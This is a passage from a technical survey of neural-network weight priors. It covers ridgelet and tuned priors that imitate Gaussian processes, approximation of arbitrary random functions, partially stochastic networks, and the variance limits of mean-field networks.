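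There is no general proof that a network with this prior approaches the target as its width grows, and Alberts and Bilionis call such a proof an important open challenge. The difficulty is that a density must be defined relative to some measure. For finitely many jointly Gaussian numbers, that measure is ordinary volume. Spaces of functions have no such volume, so Alberts and Bilionis use volume in the space of weights, which amounts to a flat measure on the weights. But equal volumes of weights do not correspond to equally large sets of functions.

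For sigmoidal units, the flat measure even makes the total probability infinite. On a bounded region, a unit is practically constant whether its threshold is 50, 500 or 5,000. The density is the same for all such thresholds, and their range is unbounded. Alberts and Bilionis describe the density as proper, but it cannot be normalized unless the hidden weights are restricted. Conditioning on data doesn't fix this, because all these thresholds fit the data equally well. The problem may never show up in a sampler that starts from moderate weights and runs for a limited time.

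Convergence can be proved if the modeller draws the hidden weights from an ordinary distribution, such as a Gaussian, and uses the density above only for the output weights. The output weights are then jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix G⁻¹, where G_ij is the inner product of units i and j in the kernel space. The network's covariance is the part of k that its units can represent. For example, if k is the covariance of Brownian motion and the only unit is the function t, the network's covariance is st, so its variance at t = 0.5 is 0.25, while that of Brownian motion is 0.5. Adding units can only increase the variance, and the covariance converges to k if weighted sums of the units are dense in the kernel space under that space's norm.

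Brownian paths are so jagged that their squared norm is infinite. The density only makes sense if every finite network has a finite squared norm, which rules out units with jumps. A density that favours smooth functions can still imitate Brownian paths. In the version with fixed hidden weights, the squared norm of a draw from a network with N units averages N, so a typical draw from a wide network is very rough, even though the density is highest at the zero function.

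Alberts and Bilionis tested their prior on Brownian motion, which the ridgelet theorem excludes. They drew 100,000 networks with 1,000 sigmoidal units and compared the networks' covariance with that of Brownian motion, min(s, t). The largest error was reportedly about 0.43, at s = t = 1, which they describe as a discrepancy of less than 5%. The true variance at that point is 1, so one of the two reported figures must be wrong. They also used a statistical test to compare the marginal distributions at individual times. With 1,000 eigenfunctions, the networks passed except near t = 0. With 500, they also failed at many times between 0.2 and 0.4. Networks with 2,500 units did about as well as those with 1,000, and extra layers made the match worse.

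With 20 eigenfunctions, which account for 99% of the variance of Brownian motion, the functions had its broad shape but not its fine jaggedness. This smoothness must come from the network or from the sampler, which had not explored functions with fast oscillations. The truncated density allows such oscillations at any size, because leaving out an eigenfunction removes the penalty on it.

Their carbon dioxide example is harder to interpret. The covariance consists of a constant and five pairs of waves, the slowest with a period of one year, and Alberts and Bilionis set the eigenvalues to λ_n = exp(−2(πn/0.18)²). For the yearly wave this is about 10^−265, which gives the wave a prior amplitude of about 10^−132 and practically rules out the cycle that the prior is supposed to favor. The formula may contain a misprint. If not, the seasonal pattern in the predictions came from elsewhere, for example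 from the initial fit to the data with which the sampler started. The network with independent weights also had three layers of 64 units instead of one layer of 1,500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

### Tuning a prior to the target

Another approach is to choose a family of weight priors with adjustable parameters and optimize them so that the network matches the target Gaussian process as closely as possible. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) does this. Each optimization step draws functions from the network and from the Gaussian process, compares their values at a finite set of inputs, and adjusts the prior to reduce the difference.

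Flam-Shepherd and colleagues had earlier tried to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which requires the probability density of the network's outputs, and this density has no formula in general. Tran and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which can be estimated from draws alone. It is the average distance between paired draws of two random functions, under the pairing that makes this average smallest.

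The families in their experiments range from independent Gaussians with adjustable variances to normalizing flows, which transform simple random numbers into weights with a complicated joint distribution. They report that networks with smooth activation functions can match popular Gaussian processes well enough, and that the tuned priors improve predictions on many regression and classification tasks. They do not prove that a given family contains a good match or that the optimizer will find it. They also call choosing a Gaussian process as the target "essentially heuristic", because no theory shows it is better than other priors.

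*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) applies the method of Flam-Shepherd and colleagues to networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output. The weights have independent Gaussian priors, whose parameters are tuned so that the network imitates a Gaussian process.

A small family can fail completely. Take a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. Its covariance depends on only four numbers, the variances of the hidden weights, the thresholds, the output weights and the added constant. If the first two are σ_w² and σ_b², the output at x has variance

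c + v(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)/2.

A target with the same variance everywhere, such as one with covariance exp(−|x − x′|²/2), requires vσ_w² = 0, which makes every draw a constant function. So no choice of the four variances gives the right covariance, at any width. More layers, dependent weights, or a different activation function can improve the match.

### Choosing the activation function

For some targets, the right activation function gives an exact answer. Let σ be the cosine, and spread each threshold evenly over a full period, from 0 to 2π. The identity for products of cosines that Hornik, Stinchcombe and White used gives

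cos(w·x + b) cos(w·x′ + b) = ½ cos(w·(x − x′)) + ½ cos(w·(x + x′) + 2b).

The last term averages to zero over b, so the covariance depends only on x − x′. If the hidden weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ and the output weights have variance 2/m, the covariance is exactly

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)).

This holds at every width m, and by Neal's argument the network approaches the Gaussian process with this covariance as m grows. The excess kurtosis of the output at any input is 1.5/m, compared with 15/m for ReLU, so even with 100 units the output at each input is very close to Gaussian. The weights are independent, unlike in the ridgelet prior. Gaussian thresholds also work if they are spread widely enough. With a standard deviation of 3, the leftover term is below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

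Other distributions of the hidden weights give other covariances. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous covariance function that depends only on x − x′ is, up to a scale factor, the average of cos(w·(x − x′)) over some distribution of w. So a single activation function is enough to produce all of these covariances. The theorem does not cover covariances that depend on the inputs in other ways, such as that of Brownian motion.

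A modeller can also keep the weight distribution simple and choose the activation function σ to produce the desired covariance. Let the hidden weight be +1 or −1 at random, and let σ(t) be e^(−t) for positive t and 0 for negative t. If the thresholds are spread evenly over a wide interval, the average of σ(x + b)σ(x′ + b) is proportional to exp(−|x − x′|). This is the roughest commonly used covariance in the Matérn family. Meronen and colleagues derived activation functions for this family in 2020. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) point out in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* that the random signs make the posterior hard to sample, and that Gaussian weights give only an approximate match.

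Their own method learns the activation function together with the variances, and in principle it works for any target covariance. In most of their experiments, σ is itself a tiny network with one hidden layer of five units. The optimizer minimizes a Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions, for which there is a formula. At a single input, the squared distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

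where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. For several inputs, a similar formula uses the two lists of means and the two covariance matrices.

The formula depends only on means and covariances, so a network with two hidden units could have a distance of zero and still be very different from a Gaussian process. The network must therefore also be wide. Sendera and colleagues argue that their method has a firmer theoretical basis than normalizing flows because the central limit theorem applies to it. But whether the limiting process has the target's covariance depends on the optimizer and on how flexible σ is, and the evidence that the covariances match is numerical.

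They tested the method on a smooth Matérn covariance with one input and with 16. Learning σ alone was not enough, but learning both σ and the variances gave much better matches than learning the variances alone. Some runs ended in poor solutions, which have a large final distance, and the remedy is to restart them.

The learned match may also not extend beyond the inputs used in the optimization. When these were all between −3 and 3, the network's random functions diverged from the target outside that range. The match held far from the training inputs when the activation function was a sum of five cosines and five sines with learned frequencies and amplitudes.

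In a regression task with one input, the tuned Gaussian priors of Tran and colleagues needed several hidden layers to do well, while normalizing flows worked best with one or two layers and bell-shaped units. The learned activation function beat both with one hidden layer. On the Boston housing data, a network with a learned activation function and one hidden layer of 128 units did about as well as the deep network of Tran and colleagues. The root-mean-square errors were 2.83 and 2.84, respectively, each with a standard deviation above 0.8.

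All these methods fix the target's length scale in advance, unless the modeller draws it at random as part of the prior. Sendera and colleagues train a second network that takes the length scale as input and returns the variances and the activation function. The modeller can then choose the length scale that makes the data most probable, as is usual with Gaussian processes. On the one-input regression data this gave 1.65, compared with 1.84 for the Gaussian process.

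## Can a network prior imitate any random function?

The ridgelet prior and the other methods so far are designed to approximate Gaussian processes. Many random functions, such as heartbeat traces or rainfall maps, are not Gaussian. A network can imitate any random function whose draws are continuous on a closed bounded region, and a single Gaussian random number can supply all the randomness. But the modeller has to build the target into the other weights, and the network may have to be enormous.

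### Agreement at every single input

Let Z and Z′ be independent standard Gaussians, and compare two random functions of one input. The first equals Z everywhere, so each draw is a horizontal line. The second is

Z cos x + Z′ sin x,

whose draws are waves with a random height and a random phase. Its variance at x is cos² x + sin² x = 1, so both functions have the marginal distribution N(0, 1) at every input. The values at x and x′ have covariance 1 for the line and cos x cos x′ + sin x sin x′ = cos(x − x′) for the wave.

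The two priors lead to different predictions. Suppose a noiseless measurement at x = 0 gives 1.5. The line must then equal 1.5 everywhere, while the wave must equal −1.5 at x = π. The measurement contains no information about the wave at x = π/2.

A theorem about the distribution of y given x, which is what ordinary regression estimates, may guarantee only that the marginal distributions match.

### One Gaussian number is enough

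Let f be a random function with continuous draws on a closed bounded region K. For every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there is a network N(z, x) with fixed weights such that, for a suitable pairing of Z with the draws of f,

|N(Z, x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x in K at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof below is a derivation from standard theorems, and its closest published relatives cover neighbouring cases.

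The first step is to write f as a function of Z. The continuous functions on K form a complete space, and the polynomials with rational coefficients are a countable dense subset of it. Every probability distribution on such a space is the distribution of G(U) for some measurable map G, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Measurability is a very weak condition that allows G to jump. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, Φ(Z) is uniform, so Z can take the place of U. *Generative Modeling* (2025) discusses a version of this result, the noise outsourcing theorem, and stresses that it gives no rates and that G may be discontinuous.

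For the random wave, G can split the binary digits of U. The digits in odd places form one uniform number, the digits in even places form another, independent one, and Φ⁻¹ turns both into Gaussians. For example, Z = 0.556 gives U ≈ 0.711, or 0.10110110 in binary. The odd places give 0.1101 = 0.8125 and the even places give 0.0110 = 0.375. Φ⁻¹ maps these to 0.89 and −0.32, so this Z produces the wave 0.89 cos x − 0.32 sin x.

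This G jumps wherever a digit changes. For example, when Z passes 0, the binary expansion of U switches from 0.0111… to 0.1000…, and the coefficient of sin x jumps from a huge positive number to a huge negative one. No network with a continuous activation function can reproduce such a jump exactly.

Lusin's theorem, which Cybenko used for classification, deals with the jumps by providing a closed bounded set A of real numbers that contains Z with probability at least 1 − δ and on which G is continuous. For z in A and x in K, the value of G(z) at x then depends continuously on the pair (z, x). Tietze's extension theorem extends this value to a continuous function on a box of pairs. The universal approximation theorem for d + 1 inputs gives a network within ε of that function on the box, and one hidden layer is enough if σ is continuous and not a polynomial.

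The result is a network prior in the usual sense. The extra input adds v_j Z to the weighted sum in hidden unit j, where v_j is the weight on that input. An ordinary network without the extra input computes the same function if its thresholds are b_j + v_j Z and all its other weights are fixed. Only the thresholds are random, and the single Gaussian number Z determines all of them.

The guarantee covers the whole function at once, so it also covers the joint distribution at any finite set of inputs. It doesn't control the mean or the variance, because the network's output could be very large in the remaining fraction δ of draws. If the largest value of |f| on K has a finite mean square, we can also make the mean-square error small by clipping the network's output at a high enough level B and then choosing δ small compared with 1/B².

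### Published relatives

For finitely many inputs, the closest published theorem is in *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (Furuya, Nelsen and Cole, 2026). It concerns maps that take one probability distribution to another by moving each sample with a continuous function. In the special case where N(0, 1) is the only starting distribution, some continuous function of Z ~ N(0, 1) has a distribution as close as desired to any target distribution of k numbers with a finite p-th moment. The k numbers can be the values of a random function at k inputs. Closeness here is in the p-Wasserstein distance, which averages the p-th powers of the gaps and then takes the p-th root.

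Earlier papers give similar results for networks. *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a ReLU network whose only input is one uniform random number can approximate any distribution on a bounded subset of k-dimensional space. *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022) does this for continuous distributions, using one Gaussian random number instead.

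The random input Z must not take any single value with positive probability. If a fair coin replaces Z, the network can produce only two functions, each with probability 1/2. Furuya and colleagues give the example of a target that equals −1 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Every function of a fair coin is at least 1/3 away from this target in 1-Wasserstein distance.

*From Distributions to Stochastic Processes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem for whole paths, concerning maps from the distribution of one random function to that of another. The output is drawn at random from a finite list of fixed paths, with probabilities computed by a network. The number of paths grows as the tolerance shrinks.

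### What the construction costs

The random part, Z, is the same for every target, so the fixed weights contain all the information about the target. The derivation requires G, so the modeller has to know the target's distribution over functions completely.

The derivation gives no bound on the size of the network. Suppose we keep ten binary digits of U for the random wave, five per coefficient. Z then selects one of 1,024 waves, and the network has to switch waves 1,023 times as Z increases. If Z falls in each switching interval with probability 10^−5, about 1% of draws fall in one of them and come out wrong. Doubling the resolution of both coefficients takes four times as many waves. For a random function built this way from ten independent Gaussians, doubling the resolution of all ten takes 1,024 times as many functions.

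Adding random inputs can make the network much smaller. With Z and Z′ as two separate inputs, the random wave is a smooth function of (Z, Z′, x), so the network needs no switching.

A prior of this kind does not have full support. As Z varies in a ReLU network, the outputs at two fixed inputs trace a polygonal line in the plane. Some discs don't touch this line, so the prior gives probability zero to the set of functions whose two values lie in such a disc. A simple fix is to take one draw in a thousand from a prior with full support, which changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001.

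The exceptional draws can also matter once data arrive. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the likelihood of the data, averaged over the good draws, is a thousandth of its maximum. If the exceptional draws fit the data perfectly, they get about 91% of the posterior probability. More data therefore usually require a closer match, as in Celli and Peccati's bound for posteriors.

### Approximation in mean square

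The oldest theorems on networks that imitate random functions use the mean-square error E|N(x) − f(x)|² at each input. Turchetti, Conti and colleagues (1998), in *On the approximation of stochastic processes by approximate identity neural networks*, proved that certain networks can make it as small as desired. Belli, Conti and colleagues (1999), in *Artificial neural networks as approximators of stochastic processes*, started from the canonical representation

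X(t) = ∫ ζ(t, s) dY(s).

Here ζ is a fixed function called the kernel, and Y is a random function whose changes over separate time intervals are uncorrelated. For Brownian motion, Y is the Brownian motion itself, and ζ(t, s) is 1 when s < t and 0 otherwise.

The representation turns the problem into ordinary function approximation. If Y is Brownian motion and ζ̂ approximates ζ, the mean-square error at t is the integral of (ζ(t, s) − ζ̂(t, s))² over s. For example, if ζ is the kernel of Brownian motion, ζ̂(t, s) could be the value of ζ with t replaced by the last multiple of 0.01 before it. The two kernels then differ on an interval of length at most 0.01, so the mean-square error is at most 0.01.

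When Y is Brownian motion, X is always Gaussian. In *Kantorovich-Type Stochastic Neural Network Operators*, Saini and Singh (2026) restrict their theorem to processes of this kind. Their hidden units are random because each one integrates a fixed bump against the random function Y. In *Representation of nonlinear random transformations by non-Gaussian stochastic neural networks*, Turchetti, Crippa and colleagues (2008) noted that all earlier results covered only Gaussian processes or linear transformations that keep them Gaussian, and extended the theory to solutions of large classes of nonlinear random differential equations.

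A newer construction needs neither a kernel nor a Gaussian assumption. Saini and Singh (2026), in *Constructive Approximation of Random Process via Stochastic Interpolation Neural Network Operators*, divide the time interval [0, T] into n equal steps of length h and use the network

N(t) = Σ X(t_k) φ((t − t_k)/h), with k running from 0 to n.

Each bump φ is the difference of two sigmoidal units and equals 1 at its own grid point and 0 at all the others. In the simplest case, φ is a tent function and N joins the values X(t_k) with straight lines. The hidden weights are fixed, and the output weights have the joint distribution of the process at the grid points. As in the ridgelet prior, the output weights depend on one another, but here the target can be any process with finite variance that is continuous in mean square.

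The mean-square error at every t is at most the largest mean-square change of the process over a time h. For Brownian motion on [0, 1] with 100 steps, the bound is 0.01, and the true error is largest halfway between grid points, where it is 0.0025.

The theorem also covers processes that jump. Consider a counter that goes up by 1 at random times, on average once per unit of time. Its mean-square change over a time of 0.01 is 0.0101, so 100 steps per unit of time give a small error at each t. But the network's output is continuous, so in every draw with a jump, the largest gap between it and the counter is at least 1/2. Large gaps occur only in a short interval around each jump, which rarely contains a given t. So a small mean-square error at each input still allows large errors somewhere in almost every draw. The derivation from one Gaussian number rules this out for random functions with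 continuous draws.

### Partially stochastic networks

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about networks in which only a few weights are random. In one version, the first hidden layer has d units with fixed weights, for d inputs, and m units with random Gaussian thresholds. The second hidden layer has fixed weights and can be as wide as necessary. The activation function is continuous, invertible and not a polynomial. ReLU isn't invertible, so a ReLU network needs 2d fixed units in the first layer, because it takes two units to pass on a number that may be negative.

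The first layer has to preserve both the input x and the noise η. Its d fixed units allow later layers to recover x exactly, and its m random units allow them to recover η. The rest is an ordinary network with x and η as inputs, so the theorem of Leshno and colleagues applies to it.

The theorem assumes that the target has a continuous generator, meaning a continuous function g of random noise η and input x such that g(η, x) has the distribution of y given x. For every ε > 0 and every λ, some choice of the fixed weights keeps the network's output within ε of g(η, x) for all x in a closed bounded region and all η of length at most λ. If η is a single standard normal number, λ = 3 covers 99.7% of draws.

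The theorem's target is the distribution of y given x, which specifies only the marginal distribution at each x. If y ~ N(0, 1) at every x, for example, the generator could be η, which gives random horizontal lines, or η cos x + η′ sin x, which gives random waves. The bound holds for all x with the same η, so the network imitates the whole random function given by the chosen generator, and a modeller who wants waves has to choose a generator that produces them.

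Sharma and colleagues call the existence of a continuous generator a weak assumption, analogous to the continuity of the target in the deterministic theorems. The assumption fails when y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, because a continuous function can't pass from −1 to 1 without taking the values in between. However, tanh(1000η) is within 0.01 of −1 or 1 in all but 0.2% of draws. By Lusin's theorem, a continuous function can approximate any measurable generator in this way, so a measurable generator is enough if the approximation may fail with small probability.

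Whether a network can imitate a given random function depends partly on which of its weights are random. If only the output weights are random, and they are Gaussian, the output at each x is Gaussian at any width, so the network can't reproduce a distribution with two peaks. The theorem also doesn't cover networks in which every weight is random, because a layer of limited width with noise in every weight can lose information about x, and the proof uses the exact value of x.

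Sharma and colleagues compared partly and fully random networks with four inference methods on eight data sets and found no systematic benefit from making all weights random. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 images, a network with random weights only in its input layer classified 95.7% correctly, compared with 94.7% for a fully random network and 95.6% for a network with no random weights. These experiments tested posteriors, so they are indirect evidence about priors. *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem to networks whose weights change continuously with depth, randomly in the first half of the network and deterministically in the second.

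### Random functions of time

For random functions of time, networks can also describe how the function changes from one moment to the next. A stochastic differential equation has the form

dX = b(t, X) dt + s(t, X) dW,

where W is Brownian motion. Over a short time h, X changes by about b·h plus a Gaussian number with standard deviation s√h. A neural stochastic differential equation uses networks for b and s.

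Kwossek, Prömel and Teichmann (2025) explain in *Universal Approximation Property of Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* that universality does not follow directly from the classical theorems. Those theorems guarantee a close approximation only on a bounded region, and some paths of X will leave any such region. A network within 0.001 of the true b on [−10, 10] could rise with slope 1,000 outside that interval. The few paths that leave the interval would then grow like e^(1000t) and dominate the mean-square error.

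Kwossek and colleagues therefore require that the networks also satisfy

|φ(t, x)| ≤ C(1 + |x|) for all x,

with a constant C that does not depend on the tolerance or the region. They prove that networks with one hidden layer of logistic or tanh units can meet this requirement for every continuous target that grows at most linearly. Deep networks can meet it by using ReLU layers to clip the output. If the original equation has a unique solution, neural equations of this kind can approximate it arbitrarily well in mean square, with the same Brownian motion driving both. They also give error estimates for sufficiently regular b and s.

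The randomness comes from a whole Brownian path W, and the networks have fixed weights. A simulation with 1,000 time steps therefore draws 1,000 Gaussian numbers for each dimension of W. The theorem covers only solutions of such stochastic differential equations, in which the future depends on the past through the present value alone.

Recurrent networks also have universality theorems. Odense (2016), in *Universal approximation theory of neural networks*, proved one for a recurrent version of the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network whose units are random. *Learning Stochastic Dynamics with Statistics-Informed Neural Network* (2022) extends a theorem about recurrent networks to Gaussian inputs. The extension holds only in probability, because an unusual input sequence can always leave the region where the approximation is good.

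The table compares the guarantees that apply to whole classes of random functions.

| Result | What is random | Target | Sense of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from standard theorems | One Gaussian number | Any random function with continuous draws on a closed bounded region | Uniform error below ε with probability near 1 |
| Saini and Singh, interpolation | One output weight per grid point | Any process in time that is continuous in mean square | Mean square at each time |
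| Sharma and colleagues | A few Gaussian thresholds or inputs | Anything with a continuous generator | Uniform error below ε for all noise up to a chosen size |
| Kwossek and colleagues | A Brownian path | Solutions of stochastic differential equations | Mean square |

### Learning a prior from many data sets

In all these theorems, the modeller knows the target process. If the process is unknown, data can take its place, but one data set usually comes from one function and so provides only one draw from the process. A collection of related data sets, such as heart recordings from many patients, provides many draws.

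Each data set needs more than one point. With one point per function, the random lines and the random waves both give N(0, 1) values at every input, so the data can't distinguish them. A single pair of points from the same function, at inputs π apart, is enough to tell them apart, because the two values are equal for a line and opposite for a wave.

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, learn a weight prior from such a collection with a model they call the Bayesian neural network process. In this prior, the weights entering each unit are jointly Gaussian with an adjustable mean and covariance matrix, and the weights entering different units are independent.

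The model computes an approximate posterior for each data set, one layer at a time. For each data point, a small auxiliary network outputs a target value for every hidden unit, together with a noise level. Given the weights of the earlier layers, fitting a unit to its target values is a linear regression, so the posterior over the unit's weights has a formula. The model draws the layer's weights from this posterior. In the last layer, the real measurements replace the target values.

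Training adjusts the auxiliary networks and the prior together. Each data set is split into context points, which the model conditions on, and target points, which it predicts. The objective is the log probability of the target points plus the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log probability of the context points under the prior. Raising this bound moves the prior towards functions like those in the collection and the approximate posterior towards the true one. Rochussen and Fortuin show that as the number of data sets grows, the objective directly targets an accurate posterior, a faithful prior and good predictions. This doesn't guarantee that the chosen network can represent the process or that training finds the best weights.

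In their experiments, the learned priors came close to several processes that are far from Gaussian: random sawtooth functions, step functions, artificial heart signals and draws from a standard network prior. Draws from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable by eye from the true functions. A Gaussian process could not match the step functions, because their values cluster around two levels, while the distribution of a Gaussian process's value at any input has a single peak. A version with attention, trained on images of handwritten digits treated as functions from pixel position to brightness, produced many recognizable digits.

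Rochussen and Fortuin then asked whether a good prior makes the choice of inference method unimportant. They compared six methods under a learned prior and a standard one, using three kinds of artificial functions and rainfall over Europe, with 16 test data sets for each. The rainfall data had no observations from Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but the methods still differed considerably.

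With few data sets, a flexible prior can overfit. One test predicted the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail, from their measurements. The model learned from two data sets, males and females, and then predicted the ages of infants. Another test used ten training data sets of gene activity in cells. The best models learned only 80% of the prior in the first test and 50% in the second, and kept the rest at standard values.

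The method needs several related data sets, and the computation it requires rises steeply with network width. Rochussen and Fortuin think a theorem about posteriors with independent Gaussian weights probably extends to priors, which would explain why Gaussian weights can produce such varied functions.

### Choosing which weights to make random

Sharma and colleagues' theorem leaves open which weights should be random in a given network. *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity* (Linhard and Filippone, October 2026) gives a method for learning this. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with an adjustable standard deviation, and the method tunes the standard deviations so that the network imitates a chosen Gaussian process. If a weight's standard deviation falls below a cutoff, the weight becomes an ordinary deterministic parameter. It isn't set to zero, as it would be in pruning, and later training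 on data can still change it.

To push standard deviations to zero, Linhard and Filippone write each one as a function of a product of D factors and penalize the squares of the factors. This is equivalent to penalizing the product u in proportion to |u|^(2/D). For D = 3 or more, the penalty becomes infinitely steep near zero, so replacing tiny values with exact zeros lowers the total loss.

The tuning compares the network and the Gaussian process at randomly chosen inputs by adding twice the squared differences between their means to the squared differences between their second moments. For the random line and the random wave, this sum is 0 at any single input but 8 at two inputs π apart. A sum of 0 doesn't guarantee a match, as with the distance Sendera and colleagues use. The wave √2 cos(x + U), with U uniform between 0 and 2π, has the same mean and covariance as Z cos x + Z′ sin x, but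 its values never exceed √2. In a test with one input, the fitted network's draws still differed in smoothness from those of the Gaussian process.

Linhard and Filippone also give a quick check of whether a choice of random weights leaves the network universal. The network needs at least two hidden layers and an activation function that is continuous, strictly monotone and not a polynomial. The first layer must then contain

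- at least as many units with random thresholds as the network has outputs, and
- at least as many units with no random weights as it has inputs.

The check counts thresholds because a random input weight is multiplied by x, so its noise disappears at x = 0. These conditions are sufficient, but not necessary, for matching the marginal distribution of y at each x.

The table shows the effect of each condition in a test with one output whose true distribution had two peaks. It gives the average Wasserstein distance (p = 1) from the true distribution.

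| Network | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two samples from the true distribution, for comparison | 0.020 |
| Noise as an extra input, all weights fixed | 0.053 |
| One random threshold in the first layer | 0.074 |
| One random input weight in the first layer | 0.284 |
| All output-layer parameters random | 0.495 |
| One random output-layer parameter | 0.568 |
| No randomness | 0.686 |
| One random threshold, but no nonlinearity | 0.935 |
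| All weights random, with fixed standard deviations | 5.411 |

With the method's own choices, the distance stayed at about 0.06 whether 6.5% or 99.6% of the parameters were fixed. Moving the same standard deviations to random places within a layer made no difference, but moving them between layers increased the distance by up to a factor of about 100.

On eight standard data sets, the method did about as well as a fully random network while keeping about half of its parameters fixed. Choosing the fixed half at random worked equally well. The models used a Gaussian distribution for numerical outcomes and class probabilities for categorical ones, so the network never had to produce a distribution with two peaks.

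## What is lost when all weights must be independent?

The partially stochastic networks of the last section put all their randomness into a few weights. Most Bayesian neural networks spread it over every weight, giving each its own independent Gaussian. This distribution, called a mean-field Gaussian, is the usual weight prior, with every mean set to 0. It is also the usual approximation to the posterior, because the exact posterior has no closed form and makes the weights depend on one another. A Gaussian that captures dependence among a million weights needs about 5 × 10^11 covariances, while a mean-field Gaussian needs two million parameters.

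Requiring independent weights does not prevent full support, since the box argument already uses independent weights. The requirement does matter for claim (c), which concerns the random functions that a network can approximate. With one hidden layer, independent weights rule out a kind of uncertainty that modellers often want. Two hidden layers make this uncertainty possible, but the standard fitting procedure often fails to produce it.

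### A cap on the uncertainty between two points

Foong and colleagues proved a limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. It holds for every width and for all means and variances. Take two inputs p and q, and a point r on the line segment between them. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

in either of two cases:

- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
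- The segment crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one of the input coordinates is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

With a single input, this means p and q lie on opposite sides of zero and r is closer to zero than either. Suppose the standard deviation of f is 0.1 at x = −1 and at x = 1. The variance at 0 is then at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the standard deviation there is at most about 0.14. A modeller with accurate measurements near −1 and 1 and none in between would normally want much wider error bars at 0.

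A network with two units practically reaches the cap. Let

f(x) = max(0, x + b₁) + max(0, −x + b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and all other weights have tiny variances. At x = 1 only the first unit is active, at x = −1 only the second, and at 0 both are. The variance is 0.01 at each end and 0.02 in the middle.

The proof splits the variance of f(x) into two parts. The first is the variance that the output weights cause when the hidden weights are fixed, averaged over the hidden weights. For fixed hidden weights it equals

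Σ Var(a_j) max(0, w_j·x + b_j)² + Var(b₀).

Each squared term is zero on one side of a plane and rises like a parabola on the other. It is therefore convex, meaning that its graph between any two points never goes above the straight line joining them. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, so this part of the variance is no larger at r than the larger of its values at p and q.

The second part is the variance that the hidden weights cause in the average output, Σ E[a_j]² Var(max(0, w_j·x + b_j)). These terms need not be convex, but along the lines in the theorem, each term grows from the zero point towards one of the two ends and is at least as large on that side as at the mirror-image point on the other. Its value at r is therefore at most its value at that end. That end is p for some units and q for others, so the cap is the sum of the two variances.

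Dependent output weights would add covariances to the first part, and these can be negative. For example, take

Z · [max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)]

with a single standard Gaussian Z, so that the three output weights are Z, −2Z and Z. The function is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 and equals Z at x = 0, which is far above the cap. Independent output weights with the same variances (1, 4 and 1) would give a variance of 8 at x = 1. The dependence contributes −8.

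### Dropout and the limits of the theorem

Monte Carlo dropout is another common way to get error bars. The network makes repeated predictions, each time switching off each hidden unit with some probability, say 5%, and the spread of the predictions serves as the uncertainty. The hidden weights are fixed, so only the convex part of the variance remains. Foong and colleagues conclude that the variance is convex along every line, which tightens the cap. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends of a line segment, it is at most 0.1 anywhere in between.

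Some versions of dropout also switch off inputs, which limits networks of any depth. With probability p, a network with one input then ignores x and returns the same value at any two inputs x and x′. If the standard deviation of its predictions is below s at both, its average predictions there can differ by at most 2s√(2/p). With p = 0.05 and s = 0.1 this is about 1.26, so the network can't predict 0 at one input and 2 at another with a standard deviation below 0.1 at both.

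Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) point out in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field theorem holds only under certain conditions. It applies to a network's numerical outputs but not to the class a classifier finally picks. It also depends on where the origin is. It does not apply to two clusters of data around x = 1 and x = 3, but it would if 2 were subtracted from every input. For a general point in a ten-dimensional box around the origin, the theorem bounds the variance by the sum of the variances at all 1,024 corners, which is very loose.

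The last objection is weaker near the centre of the box, where two opposite corners are enough to bound the variance and the bound is as tight as with one input. Foong and colleagues also fitted networks to clusters at random positions in five dimensions, where the theorem usually doesn't apply, and found the same lack of uncertainty between the clusters.

### What a second hidden layer adds

Let g and h be continuous functions on a closed bounded region, with h never negative. Foong and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field Gaussian over its weights such that, at every input in the region, the output's mean is within ε of g and its variance is within ε of h. The same holds for dropout that is not applied to the inputs.

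The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

f(x) = s₁ max(0, A(x)) + s₂ max(0, B(x)) + t.

A and B are outputs of the first hidden layer. By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues they can approximate any continuous functions, and the weights that produce them have tiny variances. A is close to g minus its minimum, and B is close to √h. The weight s₁ is practically 1, t is practically the minimum of g, and s₂ is a standard Gaussian. The result is

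f(x) ≈ g(x) + s₂√h(x).

If √h rises from 0.1 at x = ±1 to 1 at x = 0, the uncertainty is ten times larger in the middle. In a network with one hidden layer, the output weight of a ReLU unit multiplies a function with a single bend. Here s₂ multiplies whatever function the first layer produces.

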